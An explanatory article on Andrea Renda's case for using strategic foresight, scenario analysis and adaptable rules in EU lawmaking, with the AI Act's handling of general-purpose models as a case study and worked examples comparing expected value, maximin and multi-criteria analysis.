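# Andrea Renda on strategic foresight and future-proof EU rules for emerging technologies

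## What is strategic foresight, and where does Renda come into EU lawmaking?

Andrea Renda is Director of Research at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, and studies how the European Union makes laws. Renda focuses on laws for technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI), which can change a great deal between the first draft of a rule and the day companies have to follow it. In an analysis for the European Parliament in 2022 and an article in the journal *Intereconomics* in 2025, Renda argued that EU officials design laws around one expected future. Renda recommends that they study several futures at every stage of lawmaking and write rules that they can test, monitor and revise.

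Renda connects strategic foresight, a set of methods for thinking about the future, to "better regulation", the European Commission's system for preparing and reviewing laws. Scholars call the wider idea anticipatory governance, in which governments rely on foresight, early engagement and experiments to act before a technology's effects have settled.

### The methods of foresight

Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to make better decisions now. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, warns that it does not predict which future will occur. Its practitioners want officials to have already thought about whichever one does.

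Forecasting tries to predict a single future by finding the trend in past figures and extending it. The Joint Research Centre's *Strategic foresight* (2025) says that such forecasts are often close in the short term but miss "black swans", rare events with large effects that past data gave no reason to expect. A ministry deciding how many inspectors to hire next year needs a forecast, but a forecast is a weak basis for a law that may stay in force for twenty years.

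Suppose the EU wants a law on robots that deliver groceries along the pavement. A forecaster would count the robots in service in each of the past five years and project the number for 2035. Someone trained in foresight would probably start with horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change. In *Horizon scanning*, the European Environment Agency advises readers to look well beyond their own field, because many of the developments that matter to it will begin elsewhere. A scan might turn up a cheap new battery from the toy industry, or a lawsuit from a wheelchair user blocked by a parked robot.

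Analysts interpret such signs in light of megatrends, which are long-term global forces that are already visible and likely to last for decades. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023) lists fourteen of them, from urbanisation to climate change. Analysts then write scenarios, which are plausible and consistent pictures of the future. In one scenario, a single company runs every robot in Europe. In another, cities have banned the robots after a fatal accident. In a third, households own their robots, as they do bicycles.

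Officials can use scenarios to stress-test an existing or proposed policy, which means checking how it would perform under adverse conditions. Suppose the draft law requires a remote human operator for every robot. One company with a control room could comply without much trouble, but forty million households could not, and the police would have no way of checking. Stoermer (2022), in *Foresight for Better Regulation in the European Commission*, a presentation from the Joint Research Centre, compares the procedure to a wind tunnel.

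Backcasting starts from a desired future and works back to the steps needed to reach it. If the goal is a pavement that robots and wheelchair users share safely in 2040, a limit on the width of robots might have to apply by 2032, and trials to find the right width would have to start a few years before that. *The Futures Toolkit*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, groups backcasting with stress-testing as tools for deciding what to do now. They come after the tools for working out what is changing and what it might lead to.

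A foresight exercise can be simple. In the Commission format that Stoermer describes, officials from the departments concerned meet for two three-hour workshops after some desk research. They take four ready-made scenarios, with names such as "Storms" and "End game", and use pluses and minuses to mark how each policy option would fare in each. They then decide whether to adopt each option now, reject it, watch developments or prepare a contingency plan. The exercise is useful for exposing options that would work in only one kind of future, but it doesn't measure anything, and the result depends a good deal on who takes part. The European Parliament's research service uses a variant in which analysts test a policy against "wild cards", events of low probability and high impact.

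One reason to do this in advance is that governments may not have time during a crisis. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Futureproofing democracy* (2022) notes that governments were in such a hurry during the COVID-19 pandemic that they skipped impact assessments and consultations, so any thinking they had not done earlier was left undone. The foundation expects stress-tested laws to hold up better under shocks. That is reasonable, but the pandemic shows only that the usual checks failed.

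### How the Commission prepares a law

The Commission is the EU's executive and drafts nearly all its legislation. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, then amend and adopt the draft. Since 2002 the Commission has been committed to consulting the public and carrying out an impact assessment before major proposals. An impact assessment defines a problem and compares policy options for dealing with it. Officials take their methods from a manual called the Better Regulation Toolbox.

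Officials start by defining the problem. In the robot case, they would have to decide whether the problem is accidents, blocked pavements, or 27 national rulebooks that stop a manufacturer from selling across borders. The Commission then opens a call for evidence, and anyone can respond, generally within twelve weeks. For large proposals, it often also pays outside researchers for a supporting study, which is one of the ways Renda is involved in EU lawmaking.

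The next step is the baseline, which Stoermer describes as a long-term picture under "no policy change" that should include expected technological developments and be quantified as far as possible. The numbers matter because a costly licensing scheme is much easier to justify if the baseline projects ten million robots in 2035 than if it projects ten thousand.

Officials then set objectives, draw up options such as a voluntary code, a technical standard or a ban, and compare the options' economic, social and environmental effects with the baseline. They may use cost-benefit analysis, the method Renda criticises, which compares options by the money value of their expected costs and benefits. Or they may use multi-criteria analysis, which scores each option on several goals, optionally weighted, and does not require a price for everything. The European Commission wrote in *Better regulation*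 (2021) that the main test for new legislation remains whether the benefits outweigh the costs.

The draft assessment goes to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality-control body. The Board's opinion can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative, and a negative one normally means the officials have to revise the draft. The Board judges the quality of the analysis, but the commissioners make the political decision about whether the law is a good idea. If they adopt the proposal, they send it to Parliament and Council.

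The analysis tends not to keep up once Parliament and Council start amending the proposal, which they can rewrite thoroughly. In 2016 both promised to assess their own substantial amendments where they considered it necessary, but according to the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), Parliament has stopped doing so and the Council never began. The Commission is a party to this dispute, but if its account is right, even an excellent foresight exercise covers only the law as proposed, which may be rather different from the law as adopted.

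Some years after adoption, the Commission evaluates the law or runs a "fitness check" on a group of related laws. Officials ask whether the rules worked, what they cost and whether they are still needed. The think tank Bruegel, in *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), calls the framework as a whole solid but finds weakness in its application, with gaps in coverage and quality.

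### How foresight entered the system

The Commission made foresight a political priority only in 2019, according to Anghel (2024), a briefing from the Parliament's research service. The first Strategic Foresight Report followed on 9 September 2020, during the pandemic. It dealt with resilience, which the Commission divided into social and economic, geopolitical, green and digital dimensions. Commission staff had already used foresight for years, as EU Reporter noted at the time, but the Commission now wanted to use it in every policy area.

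The link to lawmaking dates from 29 April 2021, when the Commission published its Communication on better regulation, subtitled "Joining forces to make better laws". A Communication is a policy paper that binds nobody outside the Commission. This one announced that foresight would become an "integral part" of better regulation, but its detailed commitments were weaker, and an official who left foresight out would break no rule. In fields that change quickly, impact assessments and major evaluations would take account of major trends "to the extent possible". Consultations "could" include questions about the future, and the Scrutiny Board would take the more prominent role of foresight into account.

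The European Commission issued new guidelines on 3 November 2021, according to its *Better regulation* page, along with a revised toolbox containing a new chapter on strategic foresight, Tool #20. The chapter sets out a short procedure in which officials pick the megatrends or scenarios relevant to their problem, work out how these would change the problem and whom they would affect, adjust the objectives, and then design options that can cope with those changes. Evaluations, which usually look backward, should also ask whether the law will still be relevant in the future. Because scenarios take time and money to build, the Commission points officials who have neither to existing ones. *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle* (Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues, 2026) found that only 15 to 20% of impact assessments from 2020 to 2025 used foresight to shape baselines or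 options.

According to Damen (2025), in *Strategic Foresight Report 2025*, the Commission has since published a Strategic Foresight Report every year except 2024, when Europe held elections. The report of 9 September 2025, titled "Resilience 2.0", looks to 2040 and beyond. The European Economic and Social Committee, the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, welcomed it but also criticised it. In its response, also titled *Strategic Foresight Report 2025*, the committee found the analysis too close to the current political course to be of much help in preparing for anything else, and asked for several divergent scenarios and a transparent method. This criticism of the Commission's flagship foresight report resembles Renda's complaint about impact assessments.

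The latest change to the system, the Communication of 28 April 2026 on a simpler rulebook, encourages foresight but also relaxes some of the checks on new proposals. It says that rules should "embed anticipatory and long-term considerations", and it promises more use of sunset clauses, under which a law lapses on a fixed date unless the legislators renew it. It also introduces lighter treatment for "targeted" changes to existing law, on which the Scrutiny Board will issue recommendations instead of a full opinion. In cases of extreme urgency, the Commission may publish its analysis up to three months after the proposal. The minimum contents of that late analysis include the problem, the chosen approach and a cost-benefit analysis, but not foresight.

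Alberto Alemanno, a scholar of EU law, objected the next day in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) that the Commission itself decides which proposals count as targeted or urgent, and that the Board has no say. The Commission says simpler procedures will let it assess more proposals than before, including the sort it pushed through in 2025 without an impact assessment. Both may be right, since more proposals could receive some analysis while fewer receive the thorough assessment that scenarios and stress tests would have to be part of. The Commission has promised to write the changes into its guidelines and toolbox but has yet to settle the practical details. The index of the December 2025 edition of the European Commission's *Better regulation toolbox* still lists Tool #20.

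### Renda's part in the system

According to CEPS's *Andrea Renda*, Renda has been director of research at CEPS since November 2023 and is also Adjunct Professor of Digital Policy at the European University Institute in Florence, teaching a course there on the regulation of emerging technologies. Renda is also vice-chair of ESIR, the Commission's expert group on the economic and societal impact of research and innovation. ESIR publishes collectively, so its papers are evidence of the group's views and only indirect evidence of Renda's.

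Renda's involvement goes further on AI. Renda sat on the EU High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, the outside panel that wrote the Commission's 2019 AI ethics guidelines. Renda then led the project that produced *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The Commission ordered the study to prepare the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and CEPS carried it out with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The team reviewed the risks of AI to safety and fundamental rights, compared other countries' policies, and analysed 6,667 free-text answers and 408 position papers from a public consultation. It also estimated companies' compliance costs from the time each new duty, such as record-keeping or human oversight, would take.

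Renda advised on the system under criticism and on the best-known technology law to come out of it, the AI Act. That does not make Renda the Act's author. The study carries a notice that it reflects only its authors' views, and the Commission wrote its own impact assessment, published with the proposal on 21 April 2021. But the cost estimate was the conventional kind of work that better regulation requires, and the team had no precedent to check its figures against because it found no country that had tried a comprehensive AI law at the time.

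The Commission's department for research and innovation also commissioned the 2026 study of impact assessments, which includes the AI Act as one of its nine case studies. Renda was therefore reviewing, five years later, an assessment for which Renda's own team had supplied much of the evidence. This experience is useful for criticising procedure, because a critic needs to know what officials can manage in the months they have. It also leaves Renda less than independent, since CEPS is paid for such studies and the EU would presumably order more of them if it took foresight seriously.

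## Why does Renda think rules built on one expected future fail?

An official who drafts an EU law has to guess what the world will look like when companies start to obey it. Renda (2025), in *The Triple Transition and the Dawn of Quantum Policymaking*, argues that officials usually make a single guess by assuming that present trends will continue, then choose the policy that would work best if the guess came true. Renda calls this "linear policymaking" and objects to several related habits. Renda's slides with the same title list six of them beside the alternatives Renda prefers.

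| Linear policymaking | Renda's alternative |
|---|---|
| One goal: growth in GDP | A fixed long-term aim, or "North Star", with several linked goals under it |
| One reason to act: market failure | Goals that legislators set and pursue |
| One method: cost-benefit analysis | Weighted multi-criteria analysis, to bring out trade-offs |
| One future | Alternative futures |
| One policy option | Decisions in several stages |
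| One territory | Different measures for different places |

Renda attributes the focus on a single goal to the "Tinbergen principle", named after the economist Jan Tinbergen. Economists usually take it to mean that a government needs at least as many policy instruments as it has targets. Renda criticises a looser version, in which officials can pursue one target without worrying about the others, as Renda thinks they did with decarbonisation in 2019. Renda wants officials to keep well-being as the permanent aim and adapt the means, of which competitiveness is one. Renda criticises the Commission for instead shifting its priorities from resilience during the pandemic to economic security after the invasion of Ukraine.

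Renda thinks officials will tend to act late if they first look for a market failure, a case where markets left to themselves produce a bad result, such as pollution. Renda also traces the EU's cost-benefit analysis to the United States, where officials designed it for federal regulation. The EU applied it to the Bolkestein Directive, a law on cross-border services, and to asylum legislation. Renda calls this a mismatch, but accepts that the method is useful for "certain regulatory acts". A limit on lead in toys would presumably be one, since analysts can estimate both the cost of compliance and the harm avoided. It would be harder for them to estimate the value of asylum in money.

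### What "quantum" means here

Renda calls the alternative "quantum policymaking" and borrows two terms from physics. Physicists call particles entangled when they cannot fully describe one without the others. Renda applies the word to people whose well-being depends on other people's, and to policies whose effects depend on other policies. For instance, a subsidy for electric cars may raise the price of electricity and leave less money for buses.

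Renda compares the impacts of policies to a particle in superposition, which is in a combination of states until a measurement gives a definite result. The impacts are "superposed", Renda writes, and show their state only when someone observes them directly. Officials should therefore collect detailed local data once a law applies, and adjust the law if it isn't working. Renda's example is the pandemic, when similar restrictions had very different effects depending on how local authorities carried them out.

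The comparison with quantum physics adds little to this advice. A bus subsidy in Porto has a definite effect before any official measures it, even though the official doesn't know what it is. The comparison could even mislead, because physicists can use quantum theory to calculate the exact probability of each result, and officials seldom have such probabilities. Renda also goes too far in saying that economics assumes each person's well-being is independent of everyone else's, since economists have studied effects on third parties for about a century.

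### Choosing between options when the future is uncertain

When lawmakers choose between policy options, the one that works best in the most likely future may do badly after a shock. Renda suggests that a second-best option, less effective in that future but better suited to others, might prove more resilient in the long run.

Renda gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose officials are choosing between two rules for delivery robots. Option A requires companies to run all robots from central control rooms. Option B only limits the robots' width and speed. The table gives the net benefit of each option in millions of euros, with two estimates of how likely each future is.

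| Future | Option A | Option B | Probability, first estimate | Probability, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies run the robots, as expected | 100 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Households own most of the robots | −50 | 40 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Hackers take over the control rooms | −200 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Officials who consider only the expected future will choose A, by 100 to 80. To take all three into account, they can calculate an expected value, which means multiplying each result by its probability and adding up the products. On the first estimate:

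- Option A: (0.90 × 100) + (0.08 × −50) + (0.02 × −200) = 82
- Option B: (0.90 × 80) + (0.08 × 40) + (0.02 × 10) = 75.4

A is still the better choice, though the extra futures have narrowed its lead. On the second estimate, however, A is worth 40 and B is worth 65, so the officials should switch to B.

Maximin is the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It leads to B on both estimates, because the probabilities make no difference and the worst outcome is a gain of 10 under B but a loss of 200 under A.

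Officials can therefore consider several futures without adopting maximin. The expected-value calculation is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, carried out over three futures instead of one. Renda criticises reliance on a single future and on cost-benefit analysis together, but the example shows that officials could correct the first problem and still use cost-benefit analysis.

The officials would still need probabilities, and nobody can say with much confidence whether the chance of a successful hack is 2% or 10%, but a rough estimate may be enough. If household ownership remains four times as likely as the hack, A is the better choice as long as their combined probability is below about 15%. The officials then only have to judge whether it is above or below that level.

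The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, recommends a similar shortcut called breakeven analysis. In an example from *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), a regulation costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. It is worth adopting even if analysts have no idea where in that range the benefits will fall.

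### When should officials plan for the worst?

Renda cites Sunstein's 2021 book *Averting Catastrophe* as an argument for maximin. Renda does not fully endorse the rule, but calls it a "pressing question" whether governments should give priority to unlikely disasters. In articles from before and after the book, Sunstein is more guarded about maximin than Renda's summary of the book suggests. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being.

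Sunstein makes exceptions, but some hardly need maximin, because conventional cost-benefit analysis may already justify preventing a disaster that is fairly likely, or one that is unlikely but enormous. Another exception covers "fat tails", where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. The most relevant exception here is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

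Even then, Sunstein wants further conditions, which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls. Maximin is plausible when the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and when the other options could end in something unacceptable. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, most people would choose the second. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, since otherwise any imaginable disaster could determine the choice.

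Option B in the robot example does well by these standards. Its worst case is far better than A's, and it gives up only 20 million euros if the expected future occurs. But if A were worth 2 billion euros in that future instead of 100 million, officials using maximin would still choose B, because the rule is based only on the worst outcomes. They would need a very good reason to follow the rule in that case.

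This is the main objection to maximin, and Sunstein extends it to whole societies. A country might face 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each of which it could eliminate at great expense. It might spend everything on the first and have nothing left for serious but lesser hazards, including some with a 90% chance of happening. Strict precautions can also deprive a society of a technology's benefits. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean giving up large gains in health, safety and income. Supporters of maximin once used genetically modified crops and nuclear power as examples, and Sunstein finds that both now look badly out of date.

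Sunstein replies that officials can judge the size of the stakes even when they cannot estimate the odds. They can ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by ruling it out. The answers give them a crude cost-benefit test of whether to use maximin. If a catastrophe is a real possibility and waiting for more information would be imprudent, Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, though he accepts that some will prove unnecessary.

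The reply is convincing, but it supports maximin only in special cases. Sunstein also concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare" in regulation, since officials can usually estimate at least a range of probabilities. For most EU laws, then, calculating expected value across several futures gives a better argument than maximin for Renda's sturdier second-best option.

ESIR, the Commission expert group to which Renda belongs, went further than his article and recommended maximin. Under the usual definition of maximin, officials compare how bad the worst outcomes are and ignore probability. In the group's policy brief, *Transformation in the poly-crisis age*, Dixson-Declève, Dunlop and colleagues (2023) cite Sunstein but include probability, saying that a maximin strategy favours measures that make the worst case "as improbable as possible".

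The two versions can lead to different policies. For a town at risk of flooding, officials who follow the ESIR version would build a higher dyke to make a flood less likely. Officials who follow the usual version would choose the plan that leaves the town least damaged if it floods anyway, and might move the houses uphill. The ESIR version also requires some idea of what makes the disaster more or less likely, which people lack under Knightian uncertainty.

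Expected-value calculations include unlikely disasters with large effects as long as the analysts list them. In the robot example, a 2% chance of a hack lowers option A's value by 4 million euros. Dixson-Declève and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they argue that it is difficult to justify action against such disasters without maximin. Their brief is more useful on what governments lack, and Renda repeats its formula in the slides. Governments need to "learn to prepare", by investing in foresight and keeping options open, and to "prepare to learn" once a crisis has begun.

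### The AI Act as a test case

Renda's main example from technology is the AI Act. Renda writes that when the Commission began work on it in 2020, there was no mention of advanced models like GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. By the time legislators finalised the law in 2023, such models had changed the whole discussion.

The Commission's analysis for the Act only partly fits the description of linear policymaking. In the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), officials justified a law by the need to protect fundamental rights and the failure of existing rules to keep up, as well as by market failure. They considered five options, from a voluntary label to binding rules for all AI, and compared them on criteria that included coherence and proportionality as well as efficiency.

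Renda's criticism is more accurate when it concerns how the officials treated the future. They used one baseline, with forecasts that the EU market for AI would reach between €32 billion and €66 billion in 2025. They warned that a public backlash could upset these figures. In March 2020 a forecaster had predicted growth of 14.5% a year in facial recognition, but by June IBM had stopped selling the technology and Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales to the police. The officials treated this as a caveat to the baseline, however, and it concerned a change in public opinion, not in the technology. In a footnote they observed that most AI systems were, for the time being, rule-based, meaning that they followed instructions written by programmers.

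The Commission also structured the proposal around the future it expected. It sorted AI systems by intended use, so a program for screening job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would not. In the 2021 study supporting the assessment, Renda and colleagues had likewise concluded that the risks of AI depend heavily on context and specific use. This view was reasonable for the systems then on the market, but a general-purpose model, which can draft a poem or rank job applicants, has no single intended use.

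Before the law was finished, Engler and Renda (2022) pointed out in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Commission's proposal did not mention general-purpose models. They also criticised its "linear view" of how companies produce AI, in which one company puts a system on the market and is responsible for it. They described seven ways of producing AI, several of which did not fit this view. For example, a small company might build a recruitment tool on a large developer's model that it can reach only through an online interface. The small company would then be responsible for a system it could not fully inspect.

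Renda's dates are roughly right but compress the history. OpenAI had already released GPT-3 when the Commission adopted its proposal in April 2021, so a horizon scan could have picked it up, although few people knew how much such models would matter. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reports that on 29 November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council, proposed to leave general-purpose AI outside the law unless someone combined it with a high-risk application. France, the next chair, reversed course on 13 May 2022. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes new articles that would impose some duties on general-purpose systems capable of high-risk uses.

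All this happened before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks earlier, Engler (2022) complained in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* that the EU paid too much attention to models like GPT-3 and too little to how organisations used high-risk AI. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the chatbot's popularity still surprised EU legislators in 2023. The legislators had anticipated the technology, but apparently not how fast the public would adopt it.

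The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) records that the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. The Council wanted the Commission to adapt the duties for general-purpose systems later, through implementing acts, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. Parliament preferred to put requirements in the law for "foundation models", a near-synonym for general-purpose systems.

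Negotiators announced a deal on 9 December 2023, according to GIS Reports' *The AI Act*, and Renda is presumably referring to this deal when he writes "finalised". The Act was not formally adopted until 2024. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, describes the result as a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added to a framework originally designed around AI systems and their uses.

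The history supports Renda's criticism of the draft more than it supports any claim that the EU could not adapt. Legislators noticed the gap within about seven months and spent two years arguing over how to fill it. They had to attach new rules to a structure meant for something else, without an impact assessment that covered those rules from the start. If officials in 2020 had considered a scenario in which one model served thousands of different products, they would at least have asked who should be responsible for it, though they might not have found a good answer.

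### What Renda is not against

Renda acknowledges that some regulators already adapt well and names the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, but gives no details. The agency may adapt well partly because it can recommend a medicine for conditional approval on incomplete data, and the company must then keep supplying evidence. This is easier to do for one medicine than for a law covering a whole technology, so the comparison is encouraging but limited. Renda adds that such flexibility is not widespread across the Commission.

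Renda criticises rules that cannot adapt, but many rules made in advance can adapt. The EU has been moving from ex post enforcement, in which authorities act after a company has done harm, to ex ante regulation, which sets duties beforehand. In a later ESIR brief, *Embedding anticipatory governance in Europe's transitions*, Richardson, Renda and colleagues (2024) accept the logic of this move for digital technology, connecting it with the need for accountability and with citizens' difficulty in keeping any control as large technology companies grow.

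The group asks officials to examine alternative futures before choosing a rule, to consider options from doing nothing to setting detailed rules, and to leave room to adapt. A limit on the width of delivery robots could meet all these requirements, provided someone checked the pavements afterwards and the law let officials change the limit.

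## How would Renda build foresight into the Commission's toolbox, and has it happened?

Renda's most detailed plan for changing the Commission's procedures dates from June 2022, when the European Parliament's legal affairs committee asked for an outside view of the reforms announced the year before. Renda (2022), in *Assessment of current initiatives of the European Commission on better regulation*, called the EU's system one of the most sophisticated in the world but described the link between foresight and impact assessment as "in its infancy". The Joint Research Centre and the Commission's research department were already doing a lot of foresight, but Renda saw a lack of examples of officials using the resulting scenarios in a baseline.

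This was an early verdict, since the toolbox chapter on foresight was only seven months old and an impact assessment can easily take longer than that. But Renda also had in mind an earlier addition to the toolbox, the "innovation principle", under which officials should consider how a law would affect innovation. The principle also covered foresight and "innovation deals", voluntary agreements in which innovators and public authorities examine whether an EU rule hinders a new product. Felice Simonelli and Renda studied the principle in 2019 to support an interim evaluation, and Renda called the results disappointing.

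Adding a tool to the toolbox evidently doesn't guarantee that officials will use it. By 2022 the toolbox had grown to 69 tools, and Renda doubted that officials found it easy to use. He suggested turning the toolbox into an interactive guide built around the main decisions they have to make.

### Five changes to the way officials prepare a law

Renda proposed five steps to make resilience, the ability to withstand shocks and recover from them, part of ordinary lawmaking. For example, suppose the Commission is preparing a law on AI systems that read hospital scans. It expects that the software will be cheap and accurate, hospitals will employ fewer radiologists, and most hospitals will buy from the same supplier.

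Renda's first step is to make more use of foresight and scientific advice. Officials would start from the results of horizon scanning and ask scientists what could go wrong in many hospitals at once, instead of just projecting sales of the software. Renda also wants Commission departments to work from a common baseline, or at least coherent ones, so that the health department and officials drafting a cloud computing law don't assume incompatible futures. A mistake in a common baseline would affect every law based on it, but departments could reduce that risk by sharing a set of scenarios instead. Renda expects politicians to resist the whole step, because voters seldom reward spending on a disaster that hasn't happened, and governments tend to cut spare capacity in the name of efficiency.

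The second step is to stress-test laws periodically after adoption. Two years after the scan law took effect, officials might simulate a week in which the main supplier was offline and estimate how many patients would go without a diagnosis. They could also test a whole field, such as financial markets or the food chain. The Commission already presents stress tests as a way to improve major policy initiatives, but Renda also wants them used regularly to monitor existing laws. This is probably the hardest of the five steps. Renda acknowledged that no country had suitable tools for analysing the resilience of whole systems, and that officials would have to learn simulation techniques.

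Under the third step, officials could cite a lack of resilience as a reason to legislate. If the scanning software performs well and hospitals are happy with it, officials may find no market failure or ineffective existing rule, even though a single fault could halt diagnosis in twenty countries. An economist might call this a market failure, because a hospital that picks the most popular supplier ignores the risk it adds for others. Still, officials are more likely to notice the problem if the guidelines tell them to look for it.

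The fourth step is to include resilience in multi-criteria analysis. Suppose officials are comparing two versions of the scan law. In one, the EU approves a single system for all hospitals. In the other, hospitals choose among several systems and keep enough radiologists to manage for a week if every system fails. The scores, out of 10, are invented.

| Criterion | Single system | Several systems |
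|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 9 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 8 | 7 |
| Resilience | 2 | 8 |

If officials ignore resilience and weight the other two criteria equally, the single system scores higher, by 8.5 to 6. If they give resilience a weight of 20% and split the rest equally, it still scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.4. At 40%, the version with several systems scores higher, by 6.8 to 5.9. The result changes at about 29%, and the method gives officials no basis for choosing a weight above or below that. They could choose the weight that produces the answer they want, so it would be better to set the weights before anyone fills in the scores.

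Renda prefers this method to cost-benefit analysis, which he thinks tends to underrate risk and values benefits only by what citizens would pay for them. But he reported in 2022 that the Commission had mostly moved to scorecards and seldom calculated an option's net value in money. Later figures support this. In *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments*, Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues (2025) reviewed 143 assessments published between December 2019 and November 2024 for the Parliament's research service, and found that 42% quantified costs and only 26% quantified benefits. Full cost-benefit analysis therefore can't have been the usual way of choosing between options. A more common problem may be that ministers see an estimate of a law's costs but not of its benefits.

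The fifth step is to consider more decentralised options, which officials can choose only if someone has put them on the list. Anglmayer and colleagues found that a third of the assessments did not offer entirely realistic alternatives, and that officials sometimes built the options around one another. Renda believes the pandemic showed that decentralised systems with some redundancy absorb shocks better than centralised ones. That seems right for hospitals that depend on one supplier, but it isn't always true. During the pandemic, EU countries bought vaccines jointly, which spared the smaller ones from bidding against the larger ones. Officials should compare both kinds of option rather than assume the decentralised one is sturdier.

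### Working back from a long-term goal

Renda also wants proposals to start from the EU's long-term aims. In 2022 he suggested using the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which range from ending poverty to protecting the climate. Officials would state which goals a law would serve, compare the options by their effect on those goals and later measure progress against them.

Backcasting is one way to turn such a goal into a timetable. In *Strategic Foresight and Policy Evaluation*, De Vito and Taffoni (2023) draw on the work of Sitra, a Finnish fund that promotes thinking about the future. They suggest that officials work back from several scenarios, including the best and worst cases, to find actions, milestones and indicators for evaluating a law. For the scan law, the best case might be a 2040 in which no single fault can stop hospitals from diagnosing patients. Officials might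 work back from this and decide that every hospital should complete a trial week without its main supplier by 2032. In the worst case, the software might fail in 2040 with nobody able to replace it. Officials would look for the point at which this became hard to avoid, perhaps the year when medical schools stopped training enough radiologists. Evaluators could then track how many hospitals had completed the trial and how many radiologists were being trained.

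Renda's model for working with long-term goals is Denmark, where guidelines from June 2021 tell ministries to screen every government bill against the UN goals and their 169 targets. If a ministry expects significant effects, it has to describe them in the comments on the bill. But the guidelines, which Renda reproduces, require ministries to cover only direct and immediate effects, so a ministry could comply fully without thinking far ahead. Ministries can add long-term effects if these are easy to assess.

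### Resilience and the "one in, one out" rule

The 2021 reforms that made foresight part of better regulation also introduced "one in, one out". When a proposal would create new administrative burdens, officials have to find existing ones to remove, normally in the same policy area. But the Commission can take the saving from another area, report it a year later or exempt the law.

Renda thinks this rule could undermine resilience. Backup arrangements look wasteful until something breaks, so officials who need a saving may be tempted to abolish them. Suppose the scan law would make hospitals spend €30 million a year documenting their trial weeks. Officials might offset that by merging two older reports into one online form, or by ending inspections of emergency generators, and the saving on paper would be the same.

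Renda would keep the rule but limit it to "unnecessary costs", which officials can remove without losing any of a law's benefits, for instance by digitising a form or consolidating several laws into one. He complained that the Commission's 2021 Communication used the phrase in a heading but not in the text. The online form would clearly qualify. The generator inspections are harder to classify, because they appear to have no benefit in any year without a power cut. Officials therefore need to consider several futures to decide whether a cost is unnecessary, so Renda's remedy depends on the quality of their foresight. The clash is also limited because the rule covers only administrative burdens. Officials would have to offset the paperwork for the trial week but not the wages of the extra radiologists.

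There is a serious case for reducing regulatory burdens, because laws that each pass a cost-benefit test might together overwhelm a company with twelve employees and no lawyer. Officials who assess one proposal at a time could easily miss this. Governments also worry about competition from abroad. The Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules* calls simpler rules "key" to long-term competitiveness, and Euronews' *13 EU countries call for 'deep cleaning' of European laws* (2026) reports a stronger demand from member states in September 2026.

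The European consumer organisation BEUC opposes the rule outright. In *Better regulation – maximising the net benefit of legislation for society as a whole* (2022), it argued that lawmakers should judge each law on its own merits rather than trade it against another. It also wanted officials to count the cost of not regulating. Stricter emission limits cost carmakers money, for example, but lax ones cost the public money in healthcare. BEUC is right that the age or number of other laws doesn't affect whether a new one is worth having. But its argument doesn't address the small company's problem, which comes from all the laws combined. Renda's narrower version would help that company a little without putting useful protections at risk, if officials could agree on what is unnecessary.

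### How much foresight officials use

The best independent count comes from Anghel, of the Parliament's research service, who examined 63 impact assessments from January 2020 to December 2023. Nine, or 14%, drew on a dedicated foresight study. The Joint Research Centre carried out most of these studies, and outside contractors did two. The number of assessments that used some foresight rose over the period, but departments differed greatly in their methods and in how clearly and consistently they applied them.

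A dedicated study is a demanding standard, since officials can also consult existing scenarios. Renda's own team later used a different measure and found 15 to 20%, which is not much higher. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board was more generous. De Vito and Taffoni cite its report for 2022, in which it judged that 18 impact assessments had considered foresight adequately. The Board has also pressed officials to use foresight when they define the problem and design the options, not only in isolated passages. On any of these measures, foresight has advanced since Renda described it in 2022, but most officials still do without it or use it lightly.

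Foresight is even rarer once a law is in force. De Vito and Taffoni compared the EU with Wales and Portugal and found that all three were at an early stage in using foresight for evaluation. The Commission's toolbox gives officials less help with evaluating a law than with preparing one. De Vito and Taffoni point to questions that British officials have drawn up for evaluations, such as whether a policy's assumptions were robust and whether anything happened that it could not adapt to. Their article is a short comparison of institutions that does not count evaluations, so it identifies the gap without measuring its size.

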